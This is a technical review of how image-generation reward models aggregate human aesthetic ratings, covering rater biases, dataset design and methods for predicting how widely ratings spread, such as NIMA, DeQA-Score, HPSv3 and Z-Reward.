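The available information about the raters is compatible with the inference. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) lists 37 annotators aged 25 to 35 and describes them as average people without special training in art. Guo and colleagues note that 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. But these figures do not show that the raters' youth caused the saturation.

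The LAION predictor has a clearer bias, which is towards realism. Taylor and colleagues used it to score 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached a score of 6. Of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of French street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762.

### What averaging is to blame for

People share some tastes. Nearly everyone dislikes defects such as malformed hands, though some artists enjoy a generator's glitches, and pooled ratings measure such defects better than one person's ratings can. Pooled models also predict individual choices fairly well. For people whose ratings were not in PAMELA's training data, the pooled model HPSv3 picked the preferred picture 64.3% of the time, compared with 66.3% for PAMELA.

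Some of the biases the audits found have causes other than averaging. One way to identify the cause of a bias is to ask what would remove it. If predicting a separate score for each rater would remove it, then averaging erased a difference in taste. If removing it would take different raters, different pictures or a different question, the cause is the sampling. If none of these changes would remove the bias, the raters share it.

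The low scores for abstract art are the pattern most likely to result from averaging out differences in taste, since Higashi's raters differed mainly over figurative and abstract work. The choice of raters may also have lowered these scores, because the photography enthusiasts who gave most of the LAION predictor's ratings may have cared more for realism than other people do.

Pooled reward models probably fail on unconventional prompts because developers seldom asked raters to judge such requests, and trained the models on choices in which the polished picture usually won. Averaging across raters is a less likely cause. People largely agree about which picture fits a request for a dark and blurry scene, so averaging their answers would give the right result. A per-user model trained on the same kind of data could fail in the same way.

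Saturation could belong under both headings. If younger and older people do differ in how much saturation they like, a pooled score hides the difference, and whose taste the score resembles more depends on the mix of raters.

The cause of the drift towards White faces is harder to trace. CLIP shows some of it without any training on preferences, so part of the bias probably comes from the pictures and captions that CLIP learned from. The drift is much larger with HPS, which suggests that preference data made it worse. But the audit contains no new human ratings, so it cannot show whether the raters favoured White faces or the generators that supplied the training pictures drew them better.

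The preference for attractive faces seems mostly shared. It appeared under both instructions, and faces are the kind of picture people agree on most. Separate scores for each rater would largely preserve it. Whether it is a fault depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a portrait to look at may want an attractive face, but attractiveness should not affect a measure of image quality or outweigh a prompt for an unattractive face.

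Changing the instruction reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Mannering and colleagues also tried adjusting the scores afterwards for each face's predicted attractiveness. For HPSv3 on pictures from one generator, this cut the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09.

### A short audit procedure

These studies suggest a procedure that a developer could follow before using a pooled reward model:

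1. Find out who the raters were, what instruction they had, which kinds of picture they compared and which choices the developer discarded.
2. Make pairs of pictures that differ in one trait, such as saturation, realism or the age of the person shown. Score them with a prompt that leaves the trait open, then with prompts that ask for each version. Run the model that the reward model was built from as a control. With 300 pairs, the margin of error on the share of pairs the model decides one way is about 6 percentage points.
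3. Optimize a generator against the score and count how often the trait appears before and after. Then minimize the score and check whether the trait moves the other way.
4. Show the same pairs to people from several groups, keeping a record of who made each choice. Repeat some pairs on another day to separate taste from noise.
5. Compare the model's choices with theirs. If nearly everyone agrees with the model, the preference is shared. If people within each group consistently disagree with one another, averaging is erasing differences in taste. If the groups differ and the model matches the one that supplied its ratings, the sampling is at fault. If nearly everyone disagrees with the model, it has learned something that its users don't want, and a separate score for each user won't necessarily fix it.

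## Collecting ratings that keep the raters apart

Developers need to know who gave each rating, both to find out whether averaging has erased a difference in taste and to train a per-user reward model. Few of the datasets used to train pooled reward models kept this information in a usable form, so researchers have had to gather new ratings. Their choice of raters, images and question wording limits what a model can later learn.

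### Spreading the ratings

Suppose that 200 people each rate 350 pictures. That makes 70,000 ratings, about as many as there are in PAMELA, the dataset behind the per-user reward model of the same name. The developer can cover many pictures thinly or a few thoroughly:

| Ratings per picture | Number of pictures | Pictures that two people share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70,000 | none | – |
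| 15 | 4,667 | about 25 | ±25 points |
| 200 | 350 | all 350 | ±7 points |

The margin of error applies to the estimated share of people who like a picture, assuming the true share is half. With one rating per picture, the developer cannot tell whether people disagree about it. Fifteen ratings per picture are enough to distinguish a picture that divides people from one that nearly everyone likes, but not a 50–50 split from a 70–30 one. With 200 ratings per picture, the score distributions are reliable, but 350 pictures cover very little of what people ask image generators for.

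A per-user model depends more on how many ratings each person gives, which is 350 in every row. With a fixed budget, more ratings per person means fewer people. If the developer wants to measure how closely one person's ratings follow a single trait, such as saturation, the standard error of that correlation is roughly 1/√n, which is 0.05 with 350 ratings, 0.12 with 70 and 0.26 with 15. The same budget could pay for 1,000 people who give 70 ratings each, which would sample more tastes but measure each one less precisely.

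Raters also need some pictures in common, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether two people have different tastes or just saw different pictures. For the PR-AADB dataset, Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023), in *Correct for Whom*, had 165 people each choose between the photographs in 100 pairs. Everyone judged the same 20 pairs, and the other 80 were different for each person. Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026), in *XPASS-VIS*, divided their pictures into ten sets and gave each person one whole set. About 13 people rated each picture, and they share roughly 650 pictures with one another but few or none with anyone outside their group.

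### Scores, choices and repeats

Goree and colleagues preferred asking raters to choose between two photographs over asking for scores, because people have no fixed idea of how much better an 8 is than a 6. Raters could also answer that they enjoyed both photographs, enjoyed neither, or found the two too different to compare. Choices also cancel out the tendency of some raters to give higher scores than others. In *LAPIS* (Maerten, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which collected ratings of artworks on a scale from 0 to 100, people with more interest in art gave higher ratings overall (a correlation of 0.35).

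Scoring pictures takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs. Someone who scores 350 pictures has implicitly compared 61,075 pairs, although many of the differences will be too small to mean anything. Scores also give some idea of how strongly people feel. Ranking several pictures at once is a compromise between scoring and pairwise comparison.

Repeat ratings separate taste from noise, and collecting them only slightly reduces the number of pictures rated. If a developer collecting 70,000 ratings at 15 per picture used 5% of them for repeats, the dataset would cover about 230 fewer pictures.

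Hayashi and colleagues showed each person 12 artworks, 12 fashion photographs and 12 "landscapes" (one-minute video clips of walks), each of them twice.

| | Art | Fashion | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, two ratings | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Two different people | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

These correlations give a rough upper limit on how much of stable taste is private. The lower row reflects shared taste alone, and the upper row reflects shared and private taste together, so private taste makes up at most 1 − 0.24/0.57, or 58%, of stable taste in art, 67% in fashion and 61% in landscapes. The true shares are probably lower, because differences in how generously people rate also reduce the agreement between two people. The art figure is below the 74% found in Vienna, but the Vienna paintings were all abstract.

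### Which pictures and which facts about people

A reward model for an image generator will have to score generated pictures, although photographs are plentiful and ratings of artworks depend more on individual taste. Contest photographs are also limited because people rarely enter pictures they think are bad.

Recording traits such as age and education lets a developer check whether the group of raters is lopsided, and gives a model a basis for predictions when a new user hasn't rated anything. It is less clear how much these traits reveal about taste. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (Chen, Strafforello and colleagues, 2025) found that education and experience of art or photography mattered most in two large datasets. Goree and colleagues tried to predict when a participant would disagree with existing average scores. Age, gender, race, education and first language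 were not significant predictors, and even with features of the photographs added, their model explained only 2.3% of the variation. However, most of their participants came from one American university's mailing list.

Raters' traits can be misleading, as the LAPIS results show. Maerten and colleagues trained a model on the pictures and the raters' traits, but not the raters' identities. Its Spearman correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.55 when they withheld the score from a questionnaire on art interest, but barely changed when they withheld age. The drop does not establish that interest in art shapes taste, because the same people appeared in the training and test data, and the questionnaire score combined with age and nationality may have been enough to identify them. The correlation was only 0.28 for people who were not in the training data.

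Extra questions also take time. LAPIS raters used a single slider and rated about 250 artworks in half an hour, or one every 7 seconds. XPASS-Vis raters answered ten questions about each item, nine of them about emotions such as nostalgia, and took about 15 hours to rate 650 items, or 83 seconds each.

### What each dataset permits

AVA is the best source for score distributions. Its photographs come from the contest website DPChallenge, where each received between 78 and 549 votes (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012, *AVA*). The dataset gives the number of votes for each score but not who cast them, so nobody can train a per-user model on it. Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (2014), in *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*, explain that members could not see one another's votes until a contest closed, which kept the votes independent. Still, differences in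 taste don't fully account for the spread of votes. Votes tended to be least divided in contests without a set theme, which suggests that voters in the other contests also disagreed about whether a photograph fitted the theme.

FLICKR-AES has the opposite strengths. *Personalized Image Aesthetics* (2017) introduced it with 40,000 photographs and 210 paid raters. Each rater scored about 950 photographs, but each photograph has only five ratings, too few to show how opinions of it vary. The same paper introduced REAL-CUR, in which 14 people rated photographs from their own albums. This is close to how people use such a model, but nobody else rated the same photographs, so general appeal and private taste are hard to separate.

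PARA is large enough for both purposes. For *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022) had 438 people rate 31,220 photographs from 1 to 5 in half steps, and recorded their personality traits and experience of art and photography. LAPIS has a similar structure but uses artworks in 26 styles, from the Renaissance to Minimalism. XPASS-Vis reuses 2,345 of the LAPIS artworks. Its 129 raters, nearly all Japanese or Chinese, appear to be the second group in Higashi's comparison. The same people rated all three domains, so researchers can test whether someone's taste in paintings helps predict their taste in clothes.

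Three datasets of generated pictures identify their users but have other limitations. In Pick-a-Pic v2, people mostly judged pictures made from their own prompts, so differences in taste are mixed up with differences in what they asked for. PIP contains users' prompts and the pictures made from them, but Lee, Heo and Lee (2025) point out in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* that it doesn't record what those users disliked. Their own dataset, PIGBench, avoids both problems. They had a language model expand each simple prompt into four versions, made a picture from each, and asked people to rank the four. But PIGBench has only 75 users, who each ranked 5 to 15 sets.

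| Dataset | Pictures | People | Raters per picture | Judgments per person | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | about 255,000 photographs | not identified | 210 | unknown | score distributions |
| FLICKR-AES | 40,000 photographs | 210 | 5 | about 950 | per-user models |
| PARA | 31,220 photographs | 438 | 26 | about 1,840 | both |
| PR-AADB | 8,835 photographs | 165 | varies | 100 choices | testing with few examples |
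| LAPIS | 11,723 artworks | 552 | 24 | about 510 | both, for art |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | over 2 million generated | about 5,000 | mostly 1 | about 200 choices | pooled models, some user histories |
| PIP | 300,000 generated | 3,115 | 1 | about 100 | user histories |
| PIGBench | about 400 generated | 75 | 4–11 | 5–15 rankings | testing with few examples |
| PAMELA | 5,077 generated | about 200 | 15 | 365 | per-user models, rough distributions |
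| XPASS-Vis | 6,526 artworks, photographs and clips | 129 | 13 | about 680 | taste across domains |

Published dataset sizes often disagree. Maerten and colleagues list 9.7 million ratings for PARA, but that total counts the answers to 12 separate questions about each picture, plus a scene label. PARA has about 808,000 overall aesthetic ratings. The figures above for Pick-a-Pic v2 and PIP come from the same comparison by Maerten and colleagues, while Lee and colleagues give 10,000 and 1,002 users, perhaps because they used different versions or selections.

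### How PAMELA came together

Maerten and colleagues made pictures for PAMELA with Flux 2 and Nano Banana, two image generators released in 2025. They made 1,977 artistic pictures from prompts based on LAPIS and 3,100 photographic ones from prompts about subjects such as architecture, food and consumer products. The prompts varied style and content separately. If every watercolour were a landscape, a model could not separate a taste for watercolours from a taste for landscapes.

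Raters worked on an online platform that recorded their age, gender and nationality. They saw one picture at a time and rated its aesthetic quality on a slider marked bad, poor, fair, good and excellent.

Dividing the ratings into training and test data takes more care than usual, because a model can already know the picture, the person or both. If a test picture also appeared in training, a model could do well by remembering how much people liked it. The researchers therefore kept the test pictures out of the training data and tested on two groups of people:

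| Part of the data | People | Pictures | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 156 | 3,554 | 50,222 |
| Validation, seen users | 82 of the 156 | 609 | 6,551 |
| Test, seen users | the same 82 | 914 | 9,735 |
| Validation, unseen users | 16 others | 513 | 926 |
| Test, unseen users | 27 others | 914 | 2,470 |

Developers use validation data to adjust a model before the final test. Keeping the unseen users in validation separate from those in the test meant discarding about 5,000 of the original 75,000 ratings. The separation is worth losing those ratings, since a commercial system constantly gets new users with no history. But 27 people is a small group, and results averaged over them could change noticeably with a different 27. The researchers do not report having anyone rate the same picture twice, so PAMELA's data can't be used to determine how much of the disagreement among its raters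 is noise.

### How collection erases taste

The wording of the question can remove differences in taste before anyone averages the answers. For PR-AADB, Goree and colleagues reused photographs from AADB, an older dataset whose raters had scored each photograph's "aesthetic" and selected attributes to explain the score. They instead asked people which photograph they "enjoy more". When they converted these choices into a score for each photograph, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.27.

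The change of wording explains only part of that low figure. The raters and the form of the answer also differed. The older scores came from about five people per photograph, and most photographs appeared in only about three of the new pairs, so noise would have lowered the correlation even if the wording had stayed the same. But the participants' descriptions of how they chose suggest that the wording mattered. Of the 156 who answered, 59 said they relied more on the content of the photographs, 21 on the style and 73 on both. Someone who loves cows can reasonably enjoy a mediocre picture of one more than a fine picture of a desert, and a question about aesthetics may discourage that answer.

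PAMELA's slider has this weakness, because a rater may call a picture excellent without liking it. PARA's raters were also asked whether they agreed with the statement "I like the content of this photo", which is a useful safeguard. But raters may give similar answers even when the questions are separate. PARA's separate scores for aesthetics and technical quality were very closely correlated, and Marchesotti and colleagues note that members' scores for aesthetics and originality on the website Photo.net were virtually interchangeable.

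Combining datasets can also mix answers to different questions. *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (2023) describes two collections of paintings, one rated for beauty and for aesthetic quality, and the other for liking. A model trained on both could treat differences caused by the questions as differences between raters.

Filtering raters can do more damage. HPSv3's entry test, which required raters to match the established answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs, selects for conventional taste as well as care. A careful person who agrees with the established answer on 90% of such pairs would pass 96% of the time, while an equally careful person who agrees on 70% would pass only 24% of the time.

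Comparing raters with themselves is safer. Hayashi and colleagues removed 16 of 145 people whose repeated ratings differed unusually widely, who gave nearly everything the same rating, or who too often answered too quickly. None of these rules requires agreement with the majority, though the second could exclude someone who really dislikes nearly every outfit. For LAPIS, Maerten and colleagues chose lenient rules because aesthetic ratings have no right answers, and excluded only five of 552 people.

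PARA used both kinds of check. Each session of 80 photographs included five repeats and five that already had scores. The repeats test consistency, but comparing raters with existing scores can penalize unusual taste. PARA also required every rater to pass a colour-blindness test. LAPIS excluded only people who see no colour at all, so 1.2% of its raters have partial colour blindness, and a generator might also have to serve their preferences.

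Removing extreme scores can completely erase a minority opinion. Suppose that 13 people give a picture a 4 and two give it a 9. The mean is 4.7 and the standard deviation is about 1.7. A rule that drops scores more than two standard deviations from the mean removes both 9s, leaving only the 4s.

Some older datasets removed the disputed pictures instead. CUHK contains only the top and bottom tenth of 60,000 contest photographs, ranked by average score. CUHKPQ contains only pictures that at least eight of ten viewers put in the same category, high or low quality. Such pictures are easy to classify, and Murray and colleagues note that programs soon exceeded 90% accuracy on CUHK. PIGBench has the opposite bias, because Lee and colleagues removed sets of pictures that seemed unlikely to divide people. This makes it a more sensitive test of personalization, but it will exaggerate how often users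 disagree in practice.

### Pictures that go out of date

Photographs and paintings remain usable for decades, but generated pictures become outdated quickly. People comparing two pictures from an early generator often choose the one with fewer defects. A reward model trained on those choices learns what the better pictures of that time looked like, including any artefacts they had in common. Maerten and colleagues warn that such a model may steer newer generators back towards those artefacts. They did not measure this effect separately, so it is unclear how much of the harm from current reward models is due to old pictures.

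Using images from older generators may also hide individual taste, because choices between flawed images mostly reflect a shared dislike of defects. PIP's images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PIGBench's from SDXL, both much older than the generators used for PAMELA. The user histories in PIP and PIGBench could therefore understate how much the same people would disagree about better images.

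Using newer pictures only postpones the problem: Nano Banana is already more than a year old. Maerten and colleagues trained their model on PARA and LAPIS as well as PAMELA, partly to make it less dependent on one generation of software. A developer could also ask some of the original raters to score a small batch from each new generator, mixed with pictures they had rated before. If their ratings of the old pictures stay the same but the model predicts their ratings of the new ones poorly, the training pictures are out of date. If their ratings of the old pictures change too, their tastes or standards have shifted, and the developer needs to update their user histories as well.

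## Predicting the spread of ratings

Developers can train a model to predict score distributions using datasets with many ratings per picture, such as AVA, though some recent methods need only one rating per picture. A wide distribution often has causes other than disagreement between people.

### Three sources of spread

Suppose that a model gives a picture a 50% chance of a 2 and a 50% chance of a 4 on a five-point scale. Any of three situations could lie behind that prediction:

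| Source of the spread | How people would rate the picture | What would narrow the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Half always give a 2 and half always give a 4 | Knowing who is looking |
| Noise | Each person gives a 2 on some days and a 4 on others | Averaging several ratings from each person |
| Model uncertainty | Everyone gives the same rating, but the model cannot determine which | More training data or a better model |

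Disagreement between people, noise in their ratings, and uncertainty in the model call for different responses. If people disagree, a developer can offer them a choice of pictures. If their ratings are noisy, small differences in score mean little. If the model is uncertain, the developer should rely on its score less. Machine-learning researchers often call model uncertainty epistemic and all other uncertainty aleatoric, which puts disagreement and noise in the same category.

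A histogram of people's ratings mixes disagreement and noise too. In the Vienna study by Leder and colleagues, the women's ratings of a given abstract painting had a variance of about 2.43, the sum of every component except the image term. Private taste accounted for 55% of that variance, differences in how generously the women rated for 16%, and error and session effects for the other 29%. For a given face, private taste accounted for 46%. Even if a model predicted a histogram's width perfectly, only about half of the predicted variance would therefore come from differences in taste.

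Those shares are averages over 100 images. For a single image, half the average squared difference between each person's two ratings estimates the variance due to noise, and the rest of the variance comes from lasting differences between people.

The form of the question can also widen the spread. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), annotators gave pictures an overall score for visual artefacts. On 62.2% of the pictures, the highest and lowest scores differed by more than the researchers' threshold for extreme disagreement. The answers varied less when annotators marked the flawed regions instead. Some annotators had probably seen the same flaws but scored them differently.

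A developer can measure model uncertainty without new ratings by training several copies of a model from different random starting points and comparing their predictions. If every copy predicts the same wide distribution, the width probably comes from the ratings, whereas narrow distributions in different places indicate model uncertainty.

### Learning from whole histograms

The best-known early model of this kind is *NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017). It is a network trained to recognize objects, with its last layer replaced by ten outputs, one for each score in AVA. The outputs sum to 1, and training pushes them toward the histogram of votes for each photograph.

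Training needs a measure of how far apart two histograms are. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for sorting pictures into categories, ignores the order of the scores. If everyone gave a photograph a 5, cross-entropy penalizes a model that put most of its probability on 4 just as much as one that put it on 1. Talebi and Milanfar used the earth mover's distance instead, which treats each histogram as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. For ordered scores it has a simple formula:

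distance = ( (1/N) · Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|^r )^(1/r)

N is the number of possible scores. P(k) and Q(k) are the cumulative distributions, meaning the shares of ratings at or below score k in the two histograms. The researchers set r to 2 for training.

If every rater gives one picture a 3 on a five-point scale, while half the raters give another picture a 1 and half give it a 5, both pictures have a mean rating of 3.

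| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative share, everyone says 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cumulative share, half say 1 and half say 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The squared differences average 0.2, so the distance is √0.2, or 0.447. Both pictures have a mean of 3, so a model trained on squared error in the mean would incur no loss for confusing them.

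The distance still penalizes errors in spread fairly lightly. Predicting that everyone says 4 when everyone says 5 also gives 0.447, so missing a complete split is penalized no more than being one point too low. With r = 1, the penalty for missing the split would be twice the penalty for the one-point error.

NIMA predicted the mean of a photograph's ratings much better than their spread. On AVA photographs outside its training data, the best version's predicted means had a Spearman correlation of 0.612 with the actual means, but the correlation for standard deviations was only 0.218. Noise in the votes is unlikely to explain such a low figure, because about 210 votes give a photograph's standard deviation to within roughly 0.14, and the examples in the NIMA paper range from 1.04 to 2.15. Talebi and Milanfar suggest that spread depends on how unconventional a photograph's subject or style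 is, which may be harder to learn than sharpness or contrast. One example, from a contest called "Extreme super moon", had a high mean of 7.84 and a standard deviation of 2.08.

Talebi and Milanfar used only the mean of NIMA's predicted ratings when they applied it to image enhancement. To improve a photograph's tones, they tried 726 combinations of detail, shadow and brightness settings and looked for the highest predicted mean. In *Learned Perceptual Image Enhancement* (2017), they made the same mean part of the training signal for a network that enhances pictures. A setting that divided viewers could therefore score the same as one that mildly pleased them all.

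### A number for disagreement

Two AVA photographs can have the same average rating, about 5.92, even though the votes for one cluster around that value and the votes for the other cover the whole scale. Jang, Lee and Lee (2022) use such a pair in *Modeling, Quantifying, and Predicting Subjectivity of Image Aesthetics* to argue for a separate measure of how subjective a picture is. They object that the standard deviation has no upper limit and no clear meaning, but on a scale from 1 to 10 it cannot exceed 4.5.

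Their alternative comes from subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain opinions. They rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two shape parameters, α and β. Three numbers that add up to 1 then describe the picture:

pleasing = (α − 1) / (α + β)

unpleasing = (β − 1) / (α + β)

uncertain = 2 / (α + β)

If α and β are both 10, the ratings cluster around the middle and the uncertain part is 0.1. If both are 2, the curve is much wider and the uncertain part is 0.5. If both are 1, every rating is equally likely and the uncertain part is 1.

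Jang and colleagues call the last number aesthetic uncertainty. The name can confuse readers because the number describes the spread of a group's ratings, which can be high even when every rater has a firm opinion. The measure also fails for the most divisive pictures, whose ratings pile up at both ends of the scale. The best-fitting α and β can then fall below 1, which makes the uncertain part exceed 1.

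The researchers justify using a curve with one peak by testing the AVA histograms. They found one peak in 94.56% of them, two in 5.14% and three in 0.30%, so about 14,000 photographs have more than one peak. A histogram with one peak can also combine the ratings of two groups that disagree. If two equally large groups have normally distributed ratings with a standard deviation of 1, their combined histogram has one peak unless their averages are more than 2 points apart.

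This measure was also hard to predict. The best network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the true values, compared with 0.71 for its predictions of the mean. Training the network to predict α and β alongside the histogram had raised the correlation for this measure from 0.28 to 0.33.

Text researchers face the same choice of what to predict. For ratings of inappropriate language, *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) compares predicting the variance directly with predicting the whole distribution and calculating the variance from it. The distribution contains more information, because different patterns of disagreement can have the same variance. On a five-point scale, the variance is 1 if raters form two equal camps at 2 and 4, but it is also 1 if three quarters agree on 3 and the rest divide equally between 1 and 5.

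### Rating words and soft labels

Newer scoring models build on multimodal language models, which take in pictures as well as text. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. *Q-ALIGN* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to complete the sentence "The quality of the image is" with "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent". The image's score is the average of the values 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"), weighted by the probabilities of the five words. In the paper's worked example, "excellent" has a probability of 81.5% and "good" 18.5%, which gives a score of 4.81.

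Wu and colleagues liken this to averaging human votes, with the model's probabilities in place of vote frequencies. But their training data contained no vote frequencies. They divided the scale into five equal intervals and labelled each picture with the word for the interval that contained its mean rating. If half the raters call a picture bad and half call it excellent, its mean is 3 and its label is "fair". The 18.5% in the example therefore mainly reflects the model's uncertainty about which interval contains the mean, not the share of people who would say "good".

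DeQA-Score includes the spread of human ratings in its training labels. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores*, You, Cai and colleagues (2025) fit a normal distribution to the mean and variance of a picture's ratings, then cut it into five slices centred on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. After a small correction, the areas of the slices become a soft label, which gives a target probability for each of the five rating words. Training minimizes the KL divergence between this label and the model's probabilities.

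On KonIQ, a set of ordinary photographs rated for technical quality, the average distance between the predicted and human distributions was 0.186 for DeQA-Score and 0.611 for Q-Align, which tended to put nearly all its probability on one word. The difference between the models was much smaller on AI-generated pictures, which neither had seen in training (0.592 for DeQA-Score and 0.730 for Q-Align). You and colleagues represented both the predictions and the human ratings as normal distributions, so these figures do not measure how well either model matches the actual histograms.

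DeQA-Score assumes that ratings follow a normal distribution, which cannot represent two opposed groups of raters. *Revisiting MLLM Based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) lists this assumption among the method's remaining sources of error. If half the raters score a picture 1 and half score it 5, the fitted curve has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so the most probable word in the soft label is "fair", which nobody chose. Scores 1 and 5 together get only about a third of the probability, though they received all the votes. Cutting off the tails also reduces the standard deviation to about 1.3. The method suits ratings of blur and compression, where such splits are probably rare, better than ratings of taste.

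A model can also produce a distribution without human ratings. *UniWorld-V2* (2025), an image-editing system, used an off-the-shelf language model to score each edit from 0 to 5 and took the probability-weighted average as the reward. That model was not trained on ratings of edits, so the spread of its scores reflects only its own confidence. Hayashi and colleagues instead asked language models to imagine about 13 ordinary people rating a picture and to give a probability for each score. This at least asks the models to predict disagreement, though they may not be able to do so well.

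### The uncertainty in HPSv3

HPSv3 learns from choices rather than scores, but it too has a spread. Ma and colleagues replaced each picture's single score with a normal distribution that has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing picture A over picture B is then the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over all the scores the two pictures might have:

P(A over B) = ∬ S(a − b) · N(a; μ_A, σ_A) · N(b; μ_B, σ_B) da db

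loss = −log P(chosen picture over rejected picture)

S(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, and N is the normal density. If the means differ by 2, the probability that the picture with the higher mean is preferred is 88% when σ is 0 for both pictures and about 73% when σ is 2 for both.

A larger σ raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.32 if people chose the picture with the higher mean, but lowers it from 2.13 to 1.30 if they chose the other picture. Training therefore encourages a large σ wherever the model often gets the order wrong.

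Disagreement could cause some of these errors, since no single ranking is right when people's preferences differ. But HPSv3's agreement filter removed contested pairs from most of the training data, so σ mainly reflects how hard a picture is for the model to score.

Including the uncertainty raised pairwise accuracy slightly over the ordinary loss, from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPSv3's own test set and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic. Ma and colleagues did not report whether σ was larger for pictures that people disagree about.

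### How Z-Reward works

Z-Reward, which a team at Alibaba published in June 2026, goes furthest in presenting visual preference as a distribution. Jin and colleagues had annotators score generated pictures on four qualities: match to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. A rubric defines five levels for each quality, with 15 to 20 example pictures per level. Annotators then compared pictures made from the same prompt and moved scores up or down by half a point where they could see a difference, which gave a nine-level scale from 1 to 5.

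The examples would take up more than 300,000 tokens, too many to give a reward model each time it scores a picture. The team therefore trained a large teacher model to apply the rubric, and then a smaller student model to imitate the teacher's judgments.

The teacher is a multimodal language model with 27 billion parameters (27B), the numbers that training adjusts. It first writes out its reasoning about a picture and then produces a probability q(s) for each score s. The expected score, μ, is the sum of s · q(s) over the nine levels. The team trained the teacher on pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, using the human scores h_A and h_B:

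pointwise reward = 1 − |μ_A − h_A| / 4

pointwise loss = −log q(h_A)

score-gap reward = 1 − |(μ_A − μ_B) − (h_A − h_B)| / 4

The 4 is the length of the scale, which runs from 1 to 5. Suppose the human scores for two pictures are 4 and 2.5, and the teacher's expected scores are 3.8 and 2.9. The pointwise rewards are 0.95 and 0.90. The human gap is 1.5 and the teacher's gap is 0.9, so the score-gap reward is 0.85. This reward is highest when the two gaps are equal, whereas a Bradley–Terry loss uses only which picture is better and would keep pushing the two scores apart.

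The teacher generates several answers for each picture, and GRPO, an existing reinforcement learning method, makes the answers whose reward is above the group's average more likely. Jin and colleagues added direct training on the pointwise loss and on the error in the score gap, so the teacher doesn't have to learn the scale by trial and error. They compare every answer about one picture with every answer about the other.

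The student has 9 billion parameters and writes no reasoning. It learns to reproduce the teacher's distribution by minimizing

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ q_T(s) · log( q_T(s) / q_S(s) )

where q_T and q_S are the two models' probabilities. This penalizes the student for a distribution of the wrong shape even if its expected score is right. The student answers with one token, compared with about 750 for a model that writes out its reasoning.

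The team measured pairwise accuracy on pictures that several annotators had scored:

| Model and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 27B, no further training | 74.4% |
| 27B, plain fine-tuning on scores | 81.4% |
| 27B, GRPO | 86.0% |
| 27B, full method (the teacher) | 89.6% |
| 9B, plain fine-tuning on scores | 74.6% |
| 9B, trained in the same way as the teacher | 84.0% |
| 9B, learning from the teacher (the student) | 88.6% |

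The student beats a plainly fine-tuned model three times its size, but several things changed at once, so the table doesn't show how much the distribution contributed. A separate comparison isolates one use of the distribution by calculating the reward from either the score in the teacher's written answer or the distribution's expected value. The expected value gave higher accuracy, both with GRPO alone and with the full method. The distribution helped in this comparison by providing a more precise average, since two pictures with expected scores of 3.8 and 4.2 can both get a written score of 4.

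### What Z-Reward's distribution represents

Jin and colleagues describe the distribution as the model's uncertainty, not as a record of how annotators differ, and the training objectives confirm this reading. The pointwise and score-gap rewards depend only on the expected score, so the shape of the distribution around it does not affect them. The pointwise loss does affect the shape, but for a given picture it is lowest when all the probability is on the one recorded score. Any remaining spread is the teacher's uncertainty about that score. The student adds another kind of model uncertainty because it is not given the teacher's reasoning. If different lines of reasoning lead the teacher to different scores, the student learns a blend of them.

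In principle, ratings can reveal disagreement even when each picture has only one. Chen and colleagues point out that a histogram is the average of individual ratings, each of which puts all its weight on one score. If thousands of neon-coloured pictures each had one rating, and half the raters loved neon while half hated it, a model trained on the pointwise loss would learn to predict a split between high and low scores. But the data would look the same if the raters were noisy, or if half the pictures had flaws that the model could not detect.

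Z-Reward's annotators also had little freedom to follow their own tastes. They worked from a shared rubric and examples, reviewers checked their scores, and the team accepted data only from annotators who scored accurately enough in audits. This makes the scores more consistent, which is useful for judging defects such as a hand with six fingers, but it leaves less disagreement about aesthetics for a model to learn.

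The test could not have detected disagreement either. Jin and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest rating of each test picture before combining the rest. If four of five annotators gave a picture a 4 and one gave it a 1, three 4s would remain. All the reported measures compare the model's expected score with the combined human score, so none assesses the spread. Combining ratings also cancels much of the individual taste and noise that limit how accurately one person's choice can be predicted, which helps explain why accuracy is so much higher than on datasets of individual choices.

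Finally, the spread disappears when Z-Reward trains a generator, because the reward combines only the expected scores for the four qualities. Human raters judged that this training improved the generator. But a picture that the model scores 1 or 5 with equal probability gets the same reward as one that it confidently scores 3. Even if the distribution had measured disagreement, the reward would not have distinguished a divisive picture from a mediocre one.

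### Rewards that keep the spread

A developer can turn a distribution of ratings into a reward without reducing it to an average. The reward can be a low quantile, such as the 5th percentile, which about 95% of ratings reach or exceed. It can also be the share of ratings above a threshold, or the mean minus a penalty for spread, such as one standard deviation.

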